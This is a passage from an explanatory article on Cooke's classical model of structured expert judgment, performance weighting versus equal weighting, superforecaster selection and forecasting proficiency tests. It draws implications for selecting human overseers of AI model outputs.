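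B could hardly make up the difference by being more definite. To match A's product, B would need an information score of about 33, and Hanea and Nane found none above 3.5 when they simulated answers in whole percentages. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) uses a coin to show why accuracy scores differ so much more than information scores. If ten tosses give six heads, the chance of at least that many is about 0.38 for someone who believes the coin is fair and 0.0001 for someone who believes heads comes up one time in ten. Ten tosses thus separate the two by a factor of more than 2,000. Cooke and Goossens report that in a typical panel of five experts with 20 seed questions, statistical accuracy varies over four orders of magnitude and information seldom by more than a factor of three.

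Analysts choose the cut-off by trying each expert's accuracy score in turn. For each one, they combine the answers of every expert who reaches it and score the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off whose combination has the highest product. If that cut-off is the top accuracy score in the panel, one expert gets all the weight.

This happened in a panel of 11 experts on the likely effects of Asian carp in Lake Erie. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives everyone's scores, including these:

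| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.761 | 0.856 | 0.651 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.615 | 1.086 | 0.668 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.528 | 1.288 | 0.680 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 1.470 | 0.008 | 0 |

Expert 9 had the highest product but received no weight, because the cut-off applies to statistical accuracy alone. By Hanea and Nane's advice, the difference between 0.761 and 0.528 is too small to mean much, but here it determined the weights. One expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. In the Great Lakes study, seven of the nine experts received none.

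Cooke and Goossens reply that experts given zero weight are still useful, because they show how well the result would hold up without the leading expert. In the carp panel, the combination still performed well without expert 4. The objection is stronger for overseers, because if several people check a model so that one can catch what another misses, a rule that regularly gives all the weight to one of them defeats the purpose.

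When several experts keep positive weights, the analysts average their probability distributions. Suppose one expert answers 5, 15 and 25 with a weight of 0.8, and another answers 40, 50 and 60 with a weight of 0.2, again on a range of 0 to 100. The combined 90 percent interval runs from about 5 to 58, so the disagreement remains visible. Averaging the experts' numbers would instead give 12, 22 and 32, an interval that almost completely hides the second expert's view. In a variant called item weights, the weights change from question to question, so an expert who gives a wide interval on an unfamiliar topic gets less weight on that question.

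### Why not simply pick the weights that score best?

Cooke and Goossens reject searching for whatever weights make the combination score best on the seed questions, because those weights need not reflect how well each expert did. In the study of office rents, portfolio managers 1, 2 and 3 had accuracy scores of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.02. Combining managers 1 and 3 would have scored higher than using manager 1 alone or combining managers 1 and 2, so an unrestricted search would have left out the second-best expert and included a much worse one.

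Experts who know that their answers will affect their influence may also misstate their beliefs to gain more of it. Suppose an expert believes three outcomes have chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and her score is the probability she stated for the outcome that occurs. She scores 0.38 on average if she answers honestly (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), but 0.5 if she claims certainty about the first outcome. Under a *strictly proper* scoring rule, people maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. Cooke proved that the product of the two scores has this property in the long run if there is a cut-off above zero, but the proof does not determine what the cut-off should be.

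The guarantee holds only in the long run, which ten seed questions don't reach, and only for people who don't know the answers. The accuracy score depends only on the four counts, so an expert who recognised the seed answers could give very narrow intervals, deliberately set one too high and one too low, and get the top score.

### Yes-or-no judgements

Overseers mostly judge whether an output is acceptable, which is a yes-or-no question with no quantiles to estimate. In the version of Cooke's method for such questions, experts assign each event to a probability level such as 10, 20 or 90 percent, and analysts check how often the events at each level occurred. All 45 panels in Cooke and Goossens's review used quantiles instead. Hanea and Nane say that the yes-or-no version has had few applications and needs many more seed questions to give reliable scores.

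It would also miss what matters most in an overseer. The person described earlier, who rates every answer 90 percent likely to be correct without looking at any, could do well on both scores, since 90 percent is fairly definite compared with 50 percent.

### What makes a good seed question?

The method assumes that people who do well on seed questions will also do well on target questions, so the seed questions should resemble the target questions. General-knowledge questions do not work as seeds. Colson and Cooke say that experts do no better than other people on questions like the population of Venice, and that results on such questions don't predict performance in the expert's own field. In an experiment described in the 1999 guide, teachers at a technical training institution beat their students on technical questions but not on general ones. For overseers, the equivalent of a good seed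 question would be a real output from the model they will check.

The format of a seed question matters as well as its subject. Hanea and Nane recommend asking seed and target questions in exactly the same format. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

Experts should be able to make an educated guess at each question without knowing the answer. One early panel could not do this when asked how many tracked pieces of space debris had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random.

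Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about figures that will come out shortly after the session, since nobody can remember or look up the answer. If these are mixed in with the target questions, experts may not notice which ones count towards their score. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 when there are up to 35 target questions and the workshop lasts at least a day. Finding seed questions takes time, and most studies in Cooke and Goossens's review needed one to three months of work in total.

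### When seed questions depend on each other

The accuracy score counts every seed question as separate evidence, but the answers to questions from one field often share a cause. For example, a panel on political violence estimated the number of 2016 terrorist attacks in each of eight regions. If attacks surged worldwide that year, an expert who failed to foresee the surge would give estimates that were too low for most regions, and the score would count that one surprise as many separate mistakes.

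The 1999 guide told analysts to avoid such dependence as far as possible. Sometimes they made a rough adjustment for it. A study of Dutch flood defences had 47 seed values, many of them repeated measurements from the same stations, and the analysts counted them as ten when comparing its experts with those in other studies.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, October 2026) provides a way to estimate the size of the adjustment. The simplest version divides the number of seeds by a *design effect*, which is 1 for independent seeds and rises with their dependence. Analysts then use this effective number of seeds in place of *N* in 2*NI*. With a design effect of 1.5, ten seeds count as 6.7. A's score rises from 0.83 to 0.90 and B's from 0.014 to 0.069, so the ratio of A's score to B's falls from 59 to 13.

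Adding seeds helps only up to a point, as with adding judges whose errors correlate. If the positions of the true values within an expert's distributions all correlate with one another at 0.25 or more, any number of seeds is worth at most about 15 independent ones.

Calleo simulated experts whose probabilities were right. With 20 seeds and the strongest dependence tested between them, 24.8 percent of these experts scored below 0.05 on the original measure, when about 5 percent should have. A more elaborate correction, which estimates the dependence from the experts' answers, reduced this to 10.3 percent. But the correction also detects fewer bad experts. With 30 independent seeds, it flagged 45.5 percent of moderately biased experts, while the original measure flagged 53.8 percent.

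Published results are fairly sensitive to the adjustment. Calleo reanalysed 45 studies, in which 75 percent of the 453 experts had scored below 0.05. Assuming a design effect of 2 lowered that share to 52.5 percent. It also shifted more than 5 percent of the total weight between experts in 44 percent of the studies, but changed which expert had the most weight in only 9 percent. In three studies whose seeds covered the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods, Calleo estimated that 21, 18 and 20 seeds were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones.

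These estimates depend partly on assumptions about how far the dependence extends. For the 21 seeds on political violence, other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 8 to 15. Better statistics cannot remove a further limit, which is that all the experts are assessed against the same true values. If most of those values are higher than the experts expected, the experts may share a bias or the year may have been unusual, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

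In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights did not improve forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse. The original score penalised all experts too heavily, but it penalised miscalibrated experts most, so its weights still favoured better-calibrated experts. The correction is most useful when an organisation uses the score as a pass mark, because an uncorrected test with related questions can reject competent people over one surprise that affects several answers.

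## Does weighting experts by tested performance work?

Finding good seed questions takes time, so performance weighting is worth using only if it gives better answers than equal weighting. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two on 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015. The studies covered subjects including bioterrorism, air traffic control errors and sheep scab (Cooke, 2016, *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*).

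Most of the experts in these studies did badly on the seeds. In Colson and Cooke's 2018 review, 87 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05 and 233 did not. About a third scored below 0.0001, and about a fifth of the 33 panels had no expert above 0.05. Calleo's correction for related seeds would raise many of the experts' scores.

The equally weighted combination did much better than most of the experts in it, scoring above 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies. Overconfident experts tend to give narrow ranges in different places, and averaging their distributions produces a wide range that usually contains the true value. However, a very wide range may give the client little information.

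### Scoring on the seeds that set the weights

Colson and Cooke first scored both combinations on the same seed questions used to set the weights. With one fixed weight per expert, performance weighting had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy times information) in 32 of the 33 studies, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high. With weights that changed from question to question, it scored higher in 31 of the 33.

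This comparison makes performance weighting look better than it is, because some experts score well by luck. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated an expert whose probabilities are right and a severely overconfident one, whose 90 percent ranges contain the true value only 60 percent of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher accuracy score 14 percent of the time on ten seeds and 24 percent of the time on five. If a lucky expert gets a large weight and analysts score the combination on the same seeds, the luck counts as skill. Analysts also choose the cut-off that gives the best score on those seeds. Equal weighting doesn't use the seeds, so it gains from neither effect.

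The ideal test would compare both combinations with the true answers to the target questions, but those answers are rarely available. Researchers later observed the target quantities in only two of the 45 older studies in Cooke and Goossens's database, and in none of the 33 newer ones.

### Setting weights on some seeds and scoring on others

The usual substitute is cross-validation. Analysts use some of the seeds to set the weights, then score both combinations on the rest. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to train on eight and test on two, and the analysts average the results over all of them.

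Using more seeds for training makes it easier to tell good experts from bad ones, but it leaves fewer test seeds, which makes the two combinations harder to tell apart. Colson and Cooke trained on 80 percent of the seeds because the experts' weights varied much less at that size. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) had instead used every possible split, or 1,022 splits for a study with ten seeds. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the 80 percent test to 49 studies, including the earlier 33.

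| Test | Studies | Performance weighting ahead | Typical ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same seeds for weights and scores (Colson and Cooke) | 33 | 32 | 3.36 |
| Every possible split (Eggstaff and colleagues) | 62 | 45 | 2.25 or 2.46 |
| Training on 80 percent (Colson and Cooke) | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Training on 80 percent (Cooke and colleagues) | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

The ratios are geometric means. Of the two values for Eggstaff and colleagues, the first comes from Colson and Cooke and the second from Cooke. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that performance weighting would do better in at least 42 of 49 studies would be less than one in five million.

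Performance weighting's advantage comes entirely from giving narrower ranges. In the 33 studies, it had about three quarters of the statistical accuracy of equal weighting on the test seeds, but twice the information score. In the 49 studies, its average statistical accuracy was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90 percent range, so many clients would accept this trade. A client who mainly fears a value outside the stated range might reasonably prefer equal weighting.

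Eggstaff and colleagues also found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value in 74 percent of 75 million predictions. This evidence is weaker than the number of predictions suggests, because the number of splits doubles with every extra seed question. A single study with 22 seed questions, the most they used, produces about 46 million predictions, all from one panel's answers to those questions.

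Performance weighting works best when the panel has at least one very good expert. Across the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 in studies where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5 and 1.2 in the rest. In a study of obstetric fistula repair, all eight experts scored poorly. When Cooke set the weights on one or two seeds at a time and scored the result on all ten, performance weighting won only 21 of 55 comparisons. The original scores can also be unreliable. In San Diego, a study of surgical procedures, performance weighting clearly won on the seeds used to set the weights but lost at every size of training set.

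The weights in any one study can be unreliable even when the method has a good record. Twenty experts on ice sheets answered 16 seed questions in 2018, and Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these trials, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. An organisation that hired the top scorer on such a test might have hired someone else if three questions had been different.

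### Are the differences between experts just luck?

Performance weighting makes sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling the panels 1,000 times per study. For each seed question, they randomly reassigned the real experts' answers to the same number of imaginary experts, so each imaginary expert had answers from many different people. If experts differed only by chance on each question, the real panels should have looked like the scrambled ones.

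In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy beat 95 percent of its scrambled versions. Chance alone should produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

Scrambling reproduced the very low scores less well than the very high ones. A short test may therefore be better at finding people to exclude than at finding the best person. Scrambling also can't rule out causes that last for a whole session. An expert who was tired all day would do badly on most of the seeds, and this would look like a lasting difference.

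### Best guesses

Many clients want a single number instead of a range. The simplest way to get one is to average the experts' medians, but a few very high guesses can distort the average. In a study of food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of their medians was 533. Combining their full distributions and then taking the median gave an answer close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance.

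Across 570 predictions, averaging experts' medians typically produced 1.65 times the error of performance weighting and 1.46 times the error of weighting experts' distributions equally. Compared with averaging medians, performance weighting reduced the error by about 39 percent and equal weighting by about 32 percent. Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 65 and 46 percent, and in places wrongly call them reductions in error of that size. Compared with equal weighting, performance weighting reduced the error by only about 12 percent. Most of the gain therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, which requires no seed questions. Even 12 percent may be too high, because the weights were set using the same seed questions that were being predicted.

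### Clemen's objections

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and scored the experts' combined judgment on the removed question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance.

In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke reports that he checked half of Clemen's results and got the same numbers. But he argues that removing one seed question at a time is unfair to performance weighting, because it raises the weight of experts who got the removed question wrong. He and Colson later illustrated this with a coin. One expert says that heads has an 80 percent chance, and another says 20 percent. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and get equal weight, so their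 combined forecast gives tails a 50 percent chance. If analysts remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives tails only 32 percent. The analysts then score that forecast on the tail they removed. Repeating this for all ten tosses makes performance weighting look about 90 times worse than equal weighting, although the full data would give both experts the same weight.

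Cooke is right that this exaggerates the problem, but unstable weights do make predictions worse. If the weights were set using the nine remaining tosses and then tested on ten new tosses, five of them heads, the weighted combination's likelihood score would be about half that of equal weighting. Real panels with ten seed questions have a similar problem, as the ice sheet study shows.

As an alternative, Cooke split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012. That calculation assumes that the two comparisons from each study are independent, but they involve the same experts.

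Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to answer each question honestly. Some scoring rules, such as the Brier score, do this by scoring each answer separately. Cooke objects that adding up such scores can favour badly calibrated people, and gives an example of two forecasters who each state a chance of rain on 1,000 days. Forecaster 1 is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 percent of the days when she says 5 percent, and so on up to 95 percent. It never rains when forecaster 2 says 45 percent or less, and always rains when she says 55 percent or more. Forecaster 2 is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 compared with 0.17.

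Cooke uses the example to show the problem with adding up Brier scores, but it also shows the problem with relying on calibration to choose an overseer. Suppose rain stands for a model's wrong answer, and each forecaster objects when she thinks an error is more likely than not. Forecaster 2 would catch all 500 errors and never dispute a correct answer, while forecaster 1 would catch 375 errors and dispute 125 correct answers. Cooke's weights would still give forecaster 1 almost all the influence.

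### Is it worth the effort?

Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, also removed one seed at a time. Performance weighting then scored considerably lower and no longer clearly beat equal weighting. They questioned whether the improvement justified the effort of preparing seeds. Both weighting methods beat the best single expert, which is a problem for performance weighting because it gave one person all the weight in 15 of the 33 newer studies.

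Colson and Cooke reply that this test has the same bias that Cooke found in Clemen's test. They add that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ greatly from those in the original studies, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software. Eggstaff and colleagues' code also had errors, which Colson and Cooke describe as minor and corrected before using the code. Cooke or a later co-author of his took part in every study in the table above, so more independent tests would help, and the public data make them possible.

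A case study on the Great Barrier Reef found a modest benefit from performance weighting. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) asked 58 people in eight groups to predict 13 monitoring results, such as how much coral would be bleached. The median group's statistical accuracy was 0.36 with both equal weights and Cooke's usual performance weights. Performance weighting raised the median information score from 1.14 to between 1.56 and 1.68, but in some groups its best guesses were less accurate than the median individual's. All these results come from the same questions that were used to set the weights, so the benefit on new questions might be smaller.

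Hemming and colleagues conclude that weighting experts by tested performance is not guaranteed to improve results, and that decision-makers must judge whether any improvement justifies the effort. They had trouble finding enough questions that would be answered within three to six months, even though the reef is closely monitored. They also warn that people who answer by email may look up the data. They still consider seed questions useful because a client can use them to check whether a combination of expert judgments deserves trust, whichever weights it uses.

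Cooke and colleagues reply that writing clear questions takes most of the time in a study, and analysts should do it anyway. They think it is harder to find analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it to experts and clients.

Choosing experts by reputation doesn't seem to work, though it would be easier than testing them. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts rated one another. The ratings correlated with years of experience and publication record, but not with performance. Hemming and colleagues also note that credentials did not predict who would do better than the group.

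### Do good scores carry over to questions nobody can answer?

Cross-validation shows that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others from the same study. These questions usually come from the same field and share a format, and the experts answer them around the same time. The target questions may require different knowledge or skills. In the Great Lakes study, for example, an expert could know the fishing industry well and still misjudge how invasive species had affected it.

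Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to target questions if the differences between experts come from something specific to the seed questions. Hemming and colleagues ask how much seed questions can differ from target questions before scores on the seed questions stop being useful. Hardly any studies have true values for their target questions, so this can't be determined from the data.

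Cooke argues, without data, that it would be strange for experts who do better than average on the seed questions to do consistently worse on other questions, so at worst they should be no better than randomly chosen experts. But even that could do harm, because most individual experts in the 33 studies failed the accuracy test, while the equally weighted combination passed it in all but one study. If seed scores did not predict performance on other questions at all, giving one expert all the weight would replace a fairly reliable average with a randomly chosen person.

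Organisations that use overseers have an advantage here, because they can often find out later whether a model's output was right and check whether test scores predict how well overseers do on real work. But these studies measured how well people estimate quantities, so they are not direct evidence about who catches a model's errors.

### Weighting a panel of language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) applied Cooke's idea to language models answering multiple-choice questions. Each model gave a probability for every option. The researchers used 20 percent of the questions in each subject as seeds and scored the panel on the rest.

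With its standard settings, their formula makes a model's weight in a subject proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct seed answers. A model that typically gives the right answer a probability of 80 percent therefore gets twice the weight of one that typically gives it 40 percent. Cooke's formula usually produces much larger differences in weight.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question.

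| Panel | Majority vote | Equal weights | One weight per model | Weights by subject | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 87.0 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Seven models of mixed quality | 84.2 | 83.8 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Three real models and five artificial ones that fail at economics (economics questions only) | 71.6 | 67.4 | 84.7 | 88.9 | not given |

With three strong models, the weights made little difference. They helped more with seven models of mixed quality, mostly by limiting the damage from the weaker ones, but that panel still did no better than its best member. Weighting by subject did beat the best single model on MMLU, an easier test, with 94.3 percent against 93.5 percent.

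The most relevant result for choosing overseers comes from the five artificial models that were generally reliable but confidently wrong on economics. When each model had a single weight, its good answers in other subjects helped it keep influence on economics questions. Weighting by subject sharply reduced the models' influence on economics while letting them contribute elsewhere. But Zheng and Zhang built these models to fail in one clearly labelled subject, and real weaknesses may not match any label a tester thinks to use.

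Subject weights also need more seeds than a single weight per model. With five seeds per subject, the panel of seven was 85.9 percent accurate using subject weights and 86.5 percent accurate using a single weight per model. With 50 seeds per subject, subject weights did better, at 87.4 percent compared with 86.8 percent. Similarly, an employer who wants to know which kinds of question a person is unreliable on would need enough test items of each kind.

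Neither kind of weight accounts for shared errors, because each depends only on a model's own answers. If two models made the same mistakes, each would still get its full weight, and together they could outweigh a third model that was right when both were wrong.

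## Can skilled forecasters be picked out in advance?

Cooke's panels are small, and luck can strongly affect scores on a test of ten or so seed questions. Forecasting tournaments, in which thousands of people state probabilities for hundreds of future events, make it easier to see whether some people are consistently more accurate than others. Tournaments also make failures hard to hide. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, 2014) contrasts them with ordinary debate, in which people have many rhetorical ways to excuse forecasts that went wrong.

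IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a series of such tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to forecast events such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won each year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions.

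### How the project chose its best forecasters

Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests. The project then randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams of about 15, with or without training in probabilistic reasoning. They chose which questions to answer and could revise a forecast until the question closed. Each time a question closed, they saw their new Brier score. The tournament's version of the score sums the squared errors for every possible outcome, so on yes-or-no questions it is twice the version defined earlier and runs from 0 to 2.

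Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. Their average score was 0.30, compared with the 0.53 that someone would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

After each year, the project invited the top 2 percent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, to join elite teams for the next year. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) describes the rule for the first round of invitations. Candidates had to have forecast on at least 45 questions and ranked in the top 2 percent of their own experimental group, so people who had worked alone did not compete with people who had worked in teams. If someone declined, the next in line got the offer. Forecasters who skipped a question were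 given their group's average score on it, which made it harder to climb the ranking by avoiding difficult questions.

### Skill or luck?

The top 2 percent of any large group will include some people who were lucky. If forecasting were all luck, like a coin-tossing contest, this year's winners would be average next year, and if it were all skill, they would win again. If it is a mix of the two, winners keep the part of their lead that came from skill and lose the part that came from luck, an effect called regression to the mean. A second year on new questions therefore tests how much of the first year's result was skill.

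*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions and many topics. According to Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65.

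These two figures are inconsistent unless something else helped the superforecasters. If scores follow a bell curve, people in the top 2 percent average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, they should average about 1.6 standard deviations above it the next time, still better than 94 percent of people. But only about 27 percent of them should make the top 2 percent again, far fewer than 70 percent.

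Differences between forecasters also showed up early. Mellers and colleagues ranked people once the first 25 questions had closed, when the average person had tried 15. For the rest of the two years, the 100 best at that point continued to forecast better than the 100 worst, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations per question. People who did well on one region of the world or one type of question also tended to do well on others.

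Some of this consistency comes from people's circumstances. Teams and training both improved accuracy, and many forecasters kept the same team or training in both years, so a person could do well for two years partly because of the group they happened to be assigned to.

### What the elite teams added

Horowitz and colleagues separated the effect of joining an elite team from the effect of being good enough to be invited by comparing people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The two groups had almost the same record, so who was invited was close to random. An invitation raised accuracy in the following year by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). The comparison included people who declined the invitation, so the result can't be explained by only the keenest people accepting.

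This effect is larger than it looks because its unit is the spread of scores on a single question, and averages over many questions differ much less from person to person. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.29 among the 743 ordinary forecasters, so an invitation improved overall accuracy by about nine tenths of a standard deviation. Adding this to the 1.6 standard deviations that superforecasters should have kept anyway gives a lead of about 2.5. With that lead, about 70 percent of them would make the top 2 percent again, which is the share Kokotajlo reports. The calculation combines figures from different samples, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that selection produced somewhat under two thirds of the superforecasters' lead in their second year, and their new surroundings produced the rest.

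Those surroundings included able teammates, shared research, training and a title to live up to, and the comparison at the cut-off can't separate their effects. Ordinary teams, assigned at random, also beat people working alone in all four years, according to Mellers and colleagues (2019). Training had a smaller effect. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that a module of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent. The effect of practice is harder to isolate because all active forecasters got some, though superforecasters may have put more effort into it.

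An organisation that hired proven forecasters and had them work alone would therefore probably lose part of what made them so accurate. Members of the project's teams could discuss their reasoning and share information, which helps accuracy but can also spread a mistake through the whole team. Five overseers who confer may each catch more errors than they would alone, but their judgments may be less independent.

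### Predicting skill without a track record

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend that organisers with enough resources copy the project by starting with thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and selecting the top 2 percent. For everyone else, they review over 40 ways of spotting skill, in five categories. From the strongest to roughly the weakest, these are past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters (covered in a later section), behaviour during the tournament, psychological tests, and expertise, including knowledge tests and credentials.

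Mellers and colleagues measured several of these in the same 743 people. The table gives correlations with accuracy, so a higher number means a better predictor.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often the person updated each forecast | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Pattern-finding test (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge | 0.18 to 0.20 |
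| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers (Cognitive Reflection Test) | 0.15 |
| Open-minded thinking, by questionnaire | 0.10 |

Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together explained only about 10 percent of the differences in accuracy. The volunteers were unusually able, with reflection scores close to those of MIT students, so these tests might predict accuracy better in the general population.

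Updating is the best predictor in the table, but it would be little use for choosing overseers, who usually give only one verdict on an output. Forecasters who frequently update their forecasts use newer information, and the effect disappeared when Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts.

In IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition of 2018 and 2019, track records quickly became more useful than psychological tests for identifying skilled forecasters. One research group, SAGE, followed 326 volunteers on 188 questions in the first season and 547 paid online workers on 398 questions in the second. Before anyone had a record, test scores and background facts such as education explained 14 percent of the differences in skill among the volunteers and 11 percent among the paid workers. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted skill better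 than those measures did. With 80 resolved questions, all the information together explained 57 percent of the differences among the volunteers and 35 percent among the paid workers.

The best predictors of accuracy also differed between the groups. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted later accuracy better than their past accuracy did, until about 40 questions had resolved. Among the paid workers, who all had to do a minimum amount each week, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start. Education was the most useful background variable for the volunteers but almost useless for the paid workers, few of whom had a degree. SAGE also tried a rough version of Cooke's idea by asking people how confident they were in their answers to a political quiz, but overconfidence on the quiz did not consistently predict worse forecasting.

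### A one-hour test

Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed the Forecasting Proficiency Test to identify skilled forecasters without months of waiting. It combines short reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. One task checks whether people see that 9 in 100 is less than 1 in 10, and another asks them to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test takes one hour and explains 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy.

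Explaining 75 percent of the variance in accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 between test scores and accuracy. If one predicts each person's accuracy from their test score, the variance of the prediction errors is a quarter of the variance in accuracy. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical error is still half as large as it would be if one assumed that everyone was average.

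*Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, uses data from 1,194 people who took part in up to seven rounds of a study. Five of the rounds contained forecasting questions, 32 in all, on subjects such as finance, politics and energy. The researchers decided in advance to use rounds 2, 4 and 6 to predict accuracy in rounds 1 and 7. They were therefore predicting how the same people would do on the same kind of question within a few weeks, which is easier than predicting how they will do in a new job.

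Luck limits how much any test can explain. If chance accounts for a fifth of the variance in people's measured accuracy, even a perfect measure of skill can explain only 80 percent. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, so it explained 42 percent of the variance. The 75 percent figure for an hour's test probably refers to accuracy after a statistical model has removed much of the luck. The short gap between rounds and the more detailed answers, with five numbers per question, may also have raised the figure. An employer comparing test scores with raw results at work should expect a weaker relationship.

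The percentage also depends on who takes the test. If many of them are careless or confused, accuracy varies widely, and a test can explain much of that variation just by identifying those people. The same test would explain less among applicants who are all fairly good. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, reports that an earlier version of the test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. That version explained a little over 60 percent of the variance, or around 40 percent using the reasoning tasks alone. The forecasting questions take a month or more to resolve, according to the newsletter, so a full score is not available after an hour.

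Results from people already known to be superforecasters support the same conclusion. Two thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who hired only from the top quarter would have turned away the other third. The top 20 percent of test takers forecast about as accurately as the superforecasters, even though the Good Judgment Project had chosen only its top 2 percent as superforecasters. This may simply be because the test's questions make it harder for the very best forecasters to stand out.

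### Tests that adapt to the person

A test could do better at the top by giving strong candidates harder tasks. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, developed a way to do this. They treat each cognitive test as if it were one question in a longer exam, and estimate how a person's expected score depends on their skill, θ:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ))

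Scores run from 0 to 1. A high β means an easy test, and a high α means that scores rise steeply with skill. On an easy test with β = 3 and α = 1, a person of average skill (θ = 0) should score 0.95 and someone one standard deviation better should score 0.98, so the test barely separates them. People two and three standard deviations below average should score 0.73 and 0.50, so the test is useful for assessing weak candidates but not worth giving to strong ones. After each test, a computer updates its estimate of the person's skill and picks the remaining test that should reveal most about someone at that level.

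Merkle and colleagues first tried the model on 170 people recruited through Facebook, who each answered 15 forecasting questions, and then on more than 1,000 others. Choosing tests this way saved time, and the scores were closely related to how well people forecast on questions the model had not used.

The method assumes that one number, θ, describes a person's skill on every test. Merkle and colleagues call this assumption "surely incorrect" but accept it because they want to predict overall forecasting accuracy. It is a more serious problem for choosing overseers, because two people with the same θ could have quite different blind spots.

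### Tournaments compared with Cooke's panels

In a blog post for Resources, Cooke divides research on expert judgment into a science and engineering branch, where he works, and a psychology branch, where Tetlock works.

| | Good Judgment Project | Typical Cooke panel |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 3,000 | About 10 |
| Test questions | 100 or more a year | About 10 |
| Type of answer | Probability of an event | Range for an uncertain quantity |
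| Score | Brier score | Statistical accuracy times information |
| Wait for results | Months | Little or none, if the answers are already known |
| What good scorers get | A place on an elite team | More weight in the combined answer |

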